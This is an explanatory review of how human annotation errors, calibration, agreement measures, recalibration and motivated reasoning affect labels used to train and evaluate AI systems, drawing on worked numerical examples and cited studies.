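# The quality of human labels in AI training and evaluation: calibration, bias and pooled judgement

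## What human labels are and how they go wrong

A human label is a judgement that a person attaches to an item, such as a sentence, an image or a chatbot's answer, to train or test an AI system. People who give labels are called annotators, or judges in experiments where they rule on arguments. The correct label, where one exists, is called the ground truth, even if nobody knows it yet. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of the training that makes AI systems behave as people want, from choosing the data to monitoring the system in use. They add that researchers have examined these judgements remarkably little.

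Labels are often wrong, and how developers can address this depends on the kind of error. They usually ask several people to label the same item and combine the answers. This works well against careless slips but badly when most of the people make the same mistake, because their agreement makes the wrong label look more certain.

### What developers use labels for

The simplest labels are categories. For example, annotators read comments from a website and mark each one as offensive or fine. A model trained on thousands of these marks learns to sort new comments the same way.

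Chatbots need a different kind of label, because no short list of categories covers what makes an answer good. A preference comparison says which of two AI answers is better. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of dates, and the chatbot writes two versions. An annotator reads both and picks one. Developers collect many such choices and train a reward model on them: a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. The usual formula ties scores to choices like this:

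P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Annotators are expected to be equally likely to pick either of two answers with the same score, and to pick the one that scores a point higher about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so it learns to write what annotators approve of. Those answers are good only to the extent that annotators approve of good work.

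A comparison also carries little information because, as *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) points out, it records that one answer is better but not why. In the experiments of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), models that learned only from people's final choices picked the preferred answer about as often as models that also learned from their reasons. However, the models that learned only from choices had stopped checking the evidence and relied on easier cues.

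Labels also serve as answer keys. A benchmark is a set of test items with answers its makers consider correct, and a model's score is the share of items on which it matches those answers. One common type of item, natural language inference, gives a premise and a hypothesis and asks whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 such items. In one, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis says that they can cost as much as five dollars. Two annotators answered neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The annotators who chose entailment and contradiction later withdrew their answers, leaving only neutral. If a benchmark's key had listed contradiction, a model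 that correctly answered neutral would have been marked wrong. When a task has no short answer key, people grade the model's answers directly, for example on fluency or factual accuracy, and their grades can go wrong in the same ways.

### The parts of a labelling error

Survey researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Ask someone twice how much television they watched last week and they may say two hours a day the first time and four the second, though the truth was three all along. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this way of thinking over to labelling. In a survey the true value belongs to the person who answers. In labelling it belongs to the item, and the annotator is part of the measuring instrument. Their basic model is

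Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where Y is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ is the item's true label. Everything after μ is error.

Item difficulty, β, comes from the item and affects everyone who reads it. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. The term ρ is a stable tendency of one annotator. Someone without medical knowledge may mark as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and will mark it false again next month. The term σ is noise from one occasion to the next. A person who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and usually says so, may hit the wrong button when tired. The language-inference data seem to contain a real slip of this sort. One annotator defended the label "entailment" for an item about Jesuits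 in Asia with an unrelated remark about a speaker who does not understand, and all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected the remark.

Because categories can't be added to like numbers, Chew and colleagues apply the sum to an annotator's underlying tendency to give the correct label, then convert that tendency into a probability. With the logistic conversion used in their analysis, effects that add to the tendency multiply the odds. Suppose an annotator has odds of 9 to 1 of labelling an easy item correctly, or 90%. A harder item that cuts the odds to a third leaves 3 to 1, or 75%. Tiredness that then halves the odds leaves 3 to 2, or 60%.

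To see whether these parts appear in practice, Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected. It suits the purpose because four annotators worked on it in two rounds. They first gave labels, each with a one-sentence reason. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 pairs of label and reason, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Chew and colleagues treated the label with the most approvals for each item as correct and counted any other label as an error.

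Errors clustered mainly by item. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between "trials". An item one standard deviation harder than average roughly doubled the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation worse than average raised them by about a third. Ambiguity strongly predicted errors. Where annotators had accepted more than one label as valid, the odds of an error were nine times as high, equivalent to an error rate of roughly 35% rather than 6%. Sentence length and shared vocabulary had almost no predictive value.

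Two of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The ambiguity result is partly circular, because the same approvals determine which items count as ambiguous and which labels count as errors. The trials are two ways of scoring one judgement, one of which also takes the written reason into account, rather than two sittings by the same person. The 0.22 is therefore little evidence of how tiredness or mood affects labels.

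The result reversed in a second analysis, where Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected the reason for it. Differences between items nearly vanished (0.05), and differences between annotators grew to 1.19. Ambiguous items produced fewer errors of this kind, because annotators tended to stand by their own readings. In a third analysis, some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasons more readily than other pairs did. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than mistakes about a single shared truth do, which would make this one of the tasks on which annotators may rightly disagree.

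Four annotators on one task are weak evidence for that conclusion. The items also came from a pool that earlier researchers had built from cases where annotators disagreed. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators who share a heuristic would produce the same pattern as two who share a defensible interpretation. The safer conclusion is that label errors are concentrated in particular items and annotators, so developers are wrong to treat them as evenly distributed noise.

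### Random and systematic error

Random error varies without pattern between people or occasions, and averaging n independent judgements reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √n. Systematic error goes in the same direction across items or people, and averaging does not reduce it.

If an answer deserves 6 out of 10, annotators' scores might vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2, and all of them might add one point because the answer is long. The typical error (root mean square) would then be about 2.2 points for a single annotator, 1.1 for the average of 16 and 1.0 for the average of 400. Adding more annotators can't bring the error below 1.0, because averaging doesn't remove the point they all add. The average of 400 scores would usually fall within about a tenth of a point of 7, so anyone who looked only at that small spread would wrongly conclude that the answer deserves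 7.

In the model of Chew and colleagues, occasional noise is the random part of label error. Difficulty that misleads every reader in the same direction causes systematic error, which no number of annotators removes. Annotators' own tendencies can cause either kind. One person's ignorance of medicine causes systematic error across all the medical items they label, but in a large and varied group, other people's errors may cancel it out. This will not happen if everyone in the group lacks medical training, so the composition of the group matters as well as its size.

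Psychologists have identified many biases that people share. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention anchoring, where a number seen beforehand pulls an estimate towards it, and context effects, where an irrelevant extra option changes which of two things a person prefers. They expect the same biases in the feedback that trains commercial AI systems, though researchers have seldom applied this research to judgements of open-ended text.

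### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Developers rarely know the ground truth while they collect labels, so they check something that they can see, which is whether annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means they match less often than chance would predict.

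Suppose two annotators sort the same 100 comments, and each marks 20 as offensive and 80 as fine. They both mark the same 10 as offensive and the same 70 as fine, so their observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.80. By chance, both would say "offensive" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and "fine" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance agreement (Pₑ) is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had marked half the comments as offensive, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare because they depend on the mix of labels.

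Suppose both annotators now faithfully follow a guideline that defines a comment as offensive if it contains a swear word. They mark the same 20 comments as offensive, so Pₒ is 1 and kappa is 1. But if 12 of those 20 are jokes between friends, and 15 of the 80 "fine" comments are politely worded insults, both annotators are wrong on the same 27 comments. A third annotator following the same guideline would be wrong on them too, and a majority vote would keep all 27 wrong labels.

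James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes this as the difference between reliability and validity. Agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, but not whether the scheme captures what it should. Tight deadlines can raise agreement by leading annotators to use the same superficial rule, and experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share a bias. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since it can come from careless work or from items that support several readings.

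VariErr shows how hard these can be to separate. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after annotators withdrew the ones they no longer defended, and 0.69 when only labels approved by their colleagues remained. On 188 of the 500 items, at least one label was rejected by the annotator who had given it, so a good part of the disagreement was error. The rise from 0.50 to 0.69 is weaker evidence of error, because dropping labels that colleagues reject tends to raise agreement whether or not those labels were wrong. In the newspaper item, two colleagues still approved the reason for "contradiction" after the person who wrote it had withdrawn it.

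### Annotators who know less than the model

Reliable labels are harder to get when annotators know less than the system they are judging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built part of its research agenda around that case. AISI's *Cognitive Science* assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it immediately, and that the model has more expertise on the task than its raters. In its example, a model that writes code is trained on ratings from judges who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run. AISI expects such ratings to be systematically biased because people have prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots. It wants researchers to design ways of combining raters, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, that reward outputs that are actually good. The Alignment Project,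 an international fund of over £15 million, offers funding for such work.

By the institute's own account, much of this goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). The paper describes the general approach behind reward models: ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and optimise an AI system to do well by that model. It then considers what happens when people answer badly. Irving and Askell argued that a question can have a right answer that the person asked cannot give. The person may be biased, or may lack the necessary knowledge, as when a layperson has to say whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. The question may need more computation than anyone can manage, as in designing the best transit system for a city, or the right answer may depend on the customs of a particular community. By "right"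 they meant roughly the answer that the person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out to them. Nobody can run that procedure, so they called for experiments on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not.

Irving and Askell also saw that adding more judges would not be enough to fix poor judgement, because majority votes can make slightly good judgement very good but slightly bad judgement worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the worry to safety research. If AI systems come to produce that research and people approve it, the reviewers might be unable to tell whether most of it is correct or mistaken.

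AISI leaves open whether models would be better aligned if developers gave less weight to choices that raters make with low confidence, or to poorly calibrated raters, whose stated confidence does not match how often they are right. It also asks whether pooling several raters' confidence-weighted answers would help, and whether raters should discuss their preferences before they rate.

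## How well annotators know when they are right

Giving less weight to labels that annotators feel unsure about only helps if they are wrong more often when they feel unsure. An annotator is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that, for example, about 70% of the labels they give with 70% confidence are correct. A single label is either right or wrong, so measuring calibration requires many items with known answers.

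### Scoring confidence

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the annotator's stated probability of being right, and o is 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. Lower scores are better. An annotator who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. If they are right 70% of the time, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If they said 70% instead, their expected score would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

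No other answer would beat 70%. If r is the true chance of being right, the expected score works out as

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

The annotator can't change the first term by choosing a different q, and the second is zero only when q equals r, so the annotator does best by reporting r. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper, and many natural-looking rules lack it. Suppose a platform paid people in proportion to 1 minus the absolute difference between q and o. Someone who is right 70% of the time would then expect 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so they would earn more by exaggerating.

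Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, used a rule based on the Brier score to pay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone who finished got $1, and their answers determined their chance of a $5 bonus. In the simplest version of such a rule, the chance is 1 minus the Brier score, so someone who is right 70% of the time would have a 75% chance after saying 90% and a 79% chance after saying 70%. Because only the chance of a fixed prize varies, even people who dislike risk do best by reporting their true confidence. But in this example, doing so adds only 20 cents to the expected bonus. The rule also only gives people a reason to report what they believe, so someone who wrongly believes they are right 90% of the time will still say 90%.

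Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

If an annotator gives 40 labels at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, their accuracy is also 60%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. If they give another 60 labels at 90% confidence and get 42 right, their accuracy is 70% and the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of labels in each group, so here it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

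An annotator can have a low ECE without being useful. If 20% of the cells in a set of images are cancerous, someone who answers "20%" for every cell has an ECE of zero but doesn't help the developer tell which cells are cancerous. Such an annotator lacks resolution, the tendency to be more confident on the items they get right. ECE also usually measures only the most likely category, which is a weakness when there are several. For that reason, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, consider it unsuitable for items that people read in different ways, and compare the whole spread of a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers.

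### Overconfidence among crowd workers and experts

Epping and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to look at photographs of white blood cells and give the probability that each was a blast cell, the cancerous kind in this task. After brief training, the workers were right about 65% of the time, but many of their answers were at the extremes of the scale. About half of all the cells were blasts. When workers said 0%, 28% of the cells were blasts, and when they said 100%, only 68% were. The team repeated the task on DiagnosUs, an app where people, many of them medical students, compete to label medical images. These users were well calibrated in the middle of the scale but still overconfident at its ends.

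Experts are overconfident too, though apparently less so. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed people photographs of skin conditions, each with three possible diagnoses, and asked how confident they were in their answers, from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.3 percentage points among qualified dermatologists, 5.5 among doctors training in dermatology and 14.8 among medical students. Resolution, measured as the correlation between confidence and correctness, was 0.35 for the dermatologists, 0.23 for the trainees and 0.07 for the students. The students' correlation was indistinguishable from zero, so discounting their unsure answers would have brought almost no benefit.

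The groups were small, with only 14 students, and a dermatologist had chosen tempting wrong options for the questions. People tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks than easy ones, so the gaps could be smaller in routine work.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy on particular items. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, 70% of participants diagnosed one case correctly and 35% diagnosed another correctly, yet their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the first and 6.3 on the second. Giving annotators more information doesn't necessarily help. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* recounts a classic study by Stuart Oskamp in which clinicians judged one patient repeatedly, with more information each time. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy rose only modestly.

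### Ways of collecting confidence

The most direct way to record an annotator's confidence is a slider from 0% to 100%. Developers can score and correct the resulting numbers, but many people find them hard to produce. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes a more detailed form, in which annotators name the most likely category with its probability, then the next most likely, then one they consider impossible. The paper notes that accurate probabilities are often difficult to give even with this form.

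Pavlovic and colleagues had people express uncertainty in words rather than numbers. They showed them images of digits and asked about each digit from 0 to 9 separately, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". They preferred this to a checklist because people given one tend to choose the first plausible option and give the rest little thought. In one of their scoring schemes, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as ½, so someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes a probability of two-thirds for 4 and one-third for 9.

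When annotators compare answers, developers can ask them how much better the chosen answer is, for instance on a scale from 1 to 3. People may use such scales differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, 2025) proposes instead asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger.

Response time can indicate how strongly an annotator prefers one answer, without an extra question. Psychologists often model a choice as evidence that drifts, with random noise, towards one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the speed of the drift to v, the difference in reward between the two answers. The chance of choosing the better answer is then 1 / (1 + e^−v), the same formula that reward models use, and the average decision time is tanh(v/2) / (2v). When v is 4, people choose the better answer 98.2% of the time,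 and when it is 6, 99.8% of the time. A developer would need a great many choices to tell these two cases apart from the choices alone, but the average decision time is about a third shorter in the second case. In this model, if the two choices are coded as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to v.

Annotators can be slow for reasons other than doubt, such as reading slowly or having long answers to judge. Still, the skin-diagnosis experiment by Helm and colleagues suggests that response time helps indicate accuracy when people know the subject. The dermatologists were right about 80% of the time on their fastest answers and 50% on their slowest, while the medical students' accuracy was low however long they took.

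### Whether richer labels train better models

A soft label keeps a probability for every category, where an ordinary "hard" label keeps only one category. If seven of ten annotators read a scrawled digit as a 4 and three as a 9, the majority label is 4 and the soft label is 70% for 4 and 30% for 9. Developers usually train classifiers by minimising the cross-entropy,

L = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ

where q is the label's probability for category k and p is the model's. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model also answers 70% and 30%. With the majority label, it is lowest when the model answers 4 with complete certainty. The example predictions in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) show this difference: on items that divided the annotators, models trained on soft labels reproduced the spread of answers, and models trained on hard labels put nearly everything on one category.

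It is harder to establish whether soft labels also make models more accurate, because collecting several new labels per item corrects some wrong labels. A model trained on the new soft labels might beat one trained on the old labels for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people relabel images of digits, about six people per image, and trained small neural networks on either the new soft labels or the new majority labels. The top digit for each image is the same in both sets, so any difference between the networks must come from the softness.

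On handwritten digits, soft labels that counted "unsure" answers at half weight raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the network and on whether people had disagreed about the image. Pavlovic and colleagues see better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results across training runs as the larger benefits. They also had people relabel a set of deliberately ambiguous digits that AI models had generated and labelled. The human majority differed from the model's label on about a third of them, so a model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for people's.

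A soft label is unreliable when it comes from few annotators. If people would split 70 to 30 on an item, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and the resulting label will give one answer 100%. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) trained image models on individual votes, using a different one on each pass through the data. This beat averaged soft labels when each image had few votes and matched them when each had many. The advantage doesn't come from a different target, because the formula is linear in q, so drawing one vote at random per pass has the same expected loss as using the soft label.

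Evidence from medical and interactive uses is similar but more limited. In *Confidence-Based Annotation Of Brain Tumours In Ultrasound* (2025), networks trained on confidence maps outperformed networks trained on a neuroradiologist's sharp outlines. Gonville & Caius College (2023) reported on experiments in which training with uncertain labels helped systems handle uncertain human feedback, although human involvement still lowered their overall performance.

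For preference comparisons, the usual way to use strength is a margin. The reward model has to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by an amount m that grows with the strength of the preference:

L = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). If the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher, the loss without a margin is 0.13 and training changes little. With a margin of 3 the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores further apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, records that Meta used such a margin for its Llama 2 models and dropped it for Llama 3, having seen diminishing improvements at larger scale. Most developers simply discard the strength.

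How strongly annotators say they prefer an answer carries some information about whether another annotator will agree. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) took comparisons with at least three annotators, set one annotator aside, and kept only the cases in which the others all preferred the same answer. The remaining annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger. Because the test excluded cases in which the others disagreed, it can't show how informative strength is on contested comparisons, where developers would need it most.

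The effect on training was modest. Khorasani and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a plain margin added, a small model won only about 51% of the time against the same method without one. A larger model won 58% of the time on one set of prompts and 55% on another. A more elaborate method won 68% and 65%, but it also corrected for answer length and estimated a separate noise level for each prompt. With the noise level held constant, it won 62% and 57%. Another reward model picked the winners in all these tests, so the figures don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

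Tests of the other two signals have relied on substitutes for human behaviour. Chittepu's method beat other uses of margins, but the judgements about which preference was stronger came from existing scores or from a language model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's choices by speed, so that slow and fast workers are never compared with each other. In experiments with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% as much data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds a training loss designed so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned rewards. This is useful because nobody knows how closely paid annotators follow the drift model.

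### Correcting miscalibrated confidence

Developers can also correct people's stated probabilities after collecting them. The linear-in-log-odds formula does this with two numbers:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the probability that the annotator gave and f is the corrected probability. The slope α corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. A slope of 0.5 turns 0.20 into 0.33 and 0.80 into 0.67, which suits someone who overstates their certainty. The shift β corrects a lean towards one answer. With a slope of 1 and a shift of 1, a stated probability of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85, which the shift raises to 0.15. The corrected probability is 0.54, so the label changes from negative to positive. With this correction, any stated probability above 0.27 gives a positive label.

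A platform estimates each annotator's α and β by fitting a logistic regression to their answers on gold-standard items, which have trusted answers and are mixed into the work. Some annotators tend to swap the categories, which gives them a negative slope, and the formula then reverses their answers.

In the blood-cell experiments of Epping and colleagues, recalibrating annotators' probabilities left individual accuracy almost unchanged, at about 65% on Mechanical Turk and 68% on DiagnosUs, but made the crowd more accurate. The team averaged everyone's probabilities for each image and classified the cell as a blast if the average was above 50%. Recalibration raised the accuracy of these pooled judgements from 81.6% to 85.1% on Mechanical Turk and from 88.3% to 96.7% on DiagnosUs.

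Recalibration improves the crowd label by reducing the influence of people who are confident without good reason. Suppose three annotators look at a blast cell. Two give a 65% probability that it is one, and the third gives 2%. The average is 44%, so the crowd label is wrong. If the third person's answer is recalibrated with a slope of 0.2, based on their record, their 2% becomes 31%. That is still wrong, but it raises the average to 54%, which makes the crowd label right. On Mechanical Turk, six gold-standard answers per person were enough to get most of the benefit.

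Image models trained on the recalibrated labels also improved. The DiagnosUs models trained on five recalibrated judgements per image classified 89.5% of new images correctly, compared with 89.7% for models trained on the majority of about 62 yes-or-no answers per image.

Asking for probabilities without correcting them had less consistent effects. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2023) found in *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* that Mechanical Turk crowds labelled 88.2% of images correctly when members gave probabilities and 82.9% when they gave yes-or-no answers. On DiagnosUs, the two kinds of answer later produced equally accurate crowd labels.

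The result for individual recalibration also deserves some caution. Before the Mechanical Turk experiment, the team registered a plan to recalibrate the crowd's average, but they shifted their focus to individuals after seeing how well that worked. They registered no plan for the DiagnosUs experiment, although it repeated the finding with different people. In a further paper, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, the team turned recalibrated judgements into soft labels. The resulting models were more accurate and closer to expert judgement, but the team found a trade-off between a model's calibration and its match with human uncertainty.

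### When the thing to find is rare

Those experiments used blast and non-blast cells in roughly equal numbers. In practice, annotators often look for something rare, such as a tumour, a fraudulent payment or a weapon in a suitcase. When positives are rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. The opposite happens when positives are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

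Annotators' reluctance to use a rare label is partly reasonable. Suppose a cell's appearance favours "blast" by 4 to 1. If half of all cells are blasts, this one has an 80% chance of being a blast. If only a tenth are, the chance is 31%, and "not a blast" is the better guess. But missing a blast usually does more harm than a false alarm, and every annotator who knows that blasts are rare leans towards "not a blast".

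In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects crowds. Study 1 reanalysed two earlier experiments in which university students classified 300 images of blood cells, half of them blasts, in blocks with different proportions of blasts. The researchers told the students the proportion before each block. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students started with balanced blocks, then saw blocks with either 10% or 90% blasts. To imitate a crowd, Epping and colleagues drew seven answers at random for each image and took the majority.

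In most conditions, the crowd missed fewer blasts and raised fewer false alarms than its members did, but not when blasts were very rare or very common. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them. The crowd missed even more by majority vote, and its misses increased as Epping and colleagues added votes. When 90% were blasts, the crowd raised more false alarms than individuals did, and these also increased with added votes.

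They explain the reversal with a simple case. If each person independently has the same chance p of being right, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. When p is 48.9%, the majority is right 48.4% of the time.

Study 2 tested remedies on DiagnosUs with 290 participants. Two of the six authors, Epping and Erik Duhaime, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, and so have an interest in showing that its labels can be made reliable. A third of the images were gold-standard images, on which participants received feedback. The rest were unlabelled, and 20% of those were blasts in all conditions. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the gold-standard images were blasts, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider. Each participant saw only one of the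 four combinations.

The twelve best performers on the gold-standard images won prizes of between $1 and $30. Participants who gave probabilities earned points under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reporting. Awarding prizes by rank weakens that incentive, because someone who is behind can improve their chance of winning by giving extreme probabilities.

Balanced feedback brought misses and false alarms closer to equal, as intended. When half of the gold-standard images were blasts, participants missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms. They had adjusted to the proportion they saw in the feedback, although the unlabelled images were as unbalanced as before. Epping and colleagues suggest that platforms use balanced items for feedback and a separate set with the real proportion to measure performance.

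When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts, whether they answered yes or no or gave probabilities. Recalibrating each person's probabilities raised their misses to about 58% and lowered their false alarms from 10–15% to about 3%. Averaging nine people's recalibrated probabilities only reduced misses to about 55%. Epping and colleagues then applied the recalibration formula again, this time to the crowd's average, using the gold-standard images to fit it. Crowd misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Crowds that gave yes-or-no answers missed 28%, and crowds that gave uncorrected probabilities missed considerably fewer.

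Epping and colleagues suggest that correcting individuals can be unstable because each person answers few gold-standard items, and that it can overcorrect when positives are rare. Another possible reason is that each calibrated annotator allows for the rarity of positives, and averaging in effect counts that allowance once per annotator. Suppose 20% of cells are blasts and three annotators independently see evidence that favours "blast" by 3 to 1. If perfectly calibrated, each would say 43%, so the average would also be 43% and the label would be negative. But their combined evidence favours "blast" by 27 to 1, which makes the probability 87%. The data fit this explanation, since about 75% of the images with a crowd average between 29% and 43% before the second correction were blasts.

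The study doesn't show whether the first correction was needed, because it didn't test recalibrating only the crowd's average. But in their soft-label paper, the team found that recalibrating the average improved accuracy for crowds that gave yes-or-no answers or raw probabilities, which suggests that the second step can work without the first.

Finally, Epping and colleagues trained image models on each set of labels and tested them on new images with known answers. The models largely repeated the crowds' errors. With 20% blasts in the feedback, models that learned from the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. Models that learned from yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in their training labels, so they did not learn all of the bias. But every group of models had a higher expected calibration error than the labels it had learned from, which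 means its probabilities were less trustworthy. Developers who start with well-calibrated labels may therefore still need to recalibrate the finished model.

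## Motivated reasoning and prior beliefs

Recalibration works best on annotators who make the same kind of error from item to item. It can't easily correct someone who judges most claims carefully but is more lenient with those that favour their political party. That person may be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, whether or not it is accurate.

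Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with the honest use of a prior belief, which is what a person thought before seeing the evidence. Developers need to tell the two apart because better evidence can lead honest annotators to agree, but may do little to change the judgement of someone who discounts evidence they dislike.

### Disagreement without a motive

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, takes its simplest form in odds:

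posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two annotators have to label a medical claim as true or false, and both read a study with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that its results are twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The first annotator starts out 80% sure the claim is true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The study doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. The second starts at 20%, or 1 to 4, and ends at 1 to 2, or 33%. The first labels the claim "true" and the second labels it "false", although both gave the study its full weight and became more confident in the claim.

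A third annotator might also start at 20%, but dislike the claim and find reasons to ignore the study. They would stay at 20% and answer "false", just as the second annotator did. Three independent studies of the same strength would take the second annotator to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and change their label to "true", while the third annotator would ignore those studies too and stay at 20%.

Even this test can mislead, because people also have prior beliefs about sources. An annotator who sincerely believes that a journal prints whatever its sponsors want should give its studies little weight, but to an observer this looks just like ignoring unwelcome evidence.

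### Thaler's experiment on trust in news

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) avoided the problem by sending people messages that contained no evidence about their source. About 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk answered factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime under President Obama. For each question, they gave an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above their estimate, or that it was below. The message came at random from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants judged how likely it was that the message came from True News.

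Suppose someone's estimate is 400, they think the answer is equally likely to be above or below that, and they receive a message that it is above. Only True News would send this message if the answer is above 400, and only Fake News would send it if the answer is below 400. The person considers these two cases equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1, whatever they believed about crime beforehand. Anyone who follows Bayes' rule should therefore trust this message just as much as they would have trusted the opposite one.

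Participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. Trust in messages on neutral topics was in between. The partisan gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and larger among stronger partisans. People also put more trust in favorable messages about their performance in the experiment. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a preregistered plan, and the main results held.

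Thaler treats the motive as if it were an extra piece of evidence:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m_true − m_fake)

Here m is how attractive the person finds each conclusion, and φ is how much they let that influence them. When φ is zero, the formula is Bayes' rule. If average trust was around 50%, a 9-point gap means trust was roughly 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones. A motive of that size multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2, so one study with a likelihood ratio of 2 would easily outweigh it.

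This bias led participants to trust Fake News more than True News on the political topics. Their estimates were often already wrong in the direction that suited their party, so they welcomed the message that reinforced the error. Annotators might distrust corrections on gold-standard items for the same reason, though Thaler didn't study labelling.

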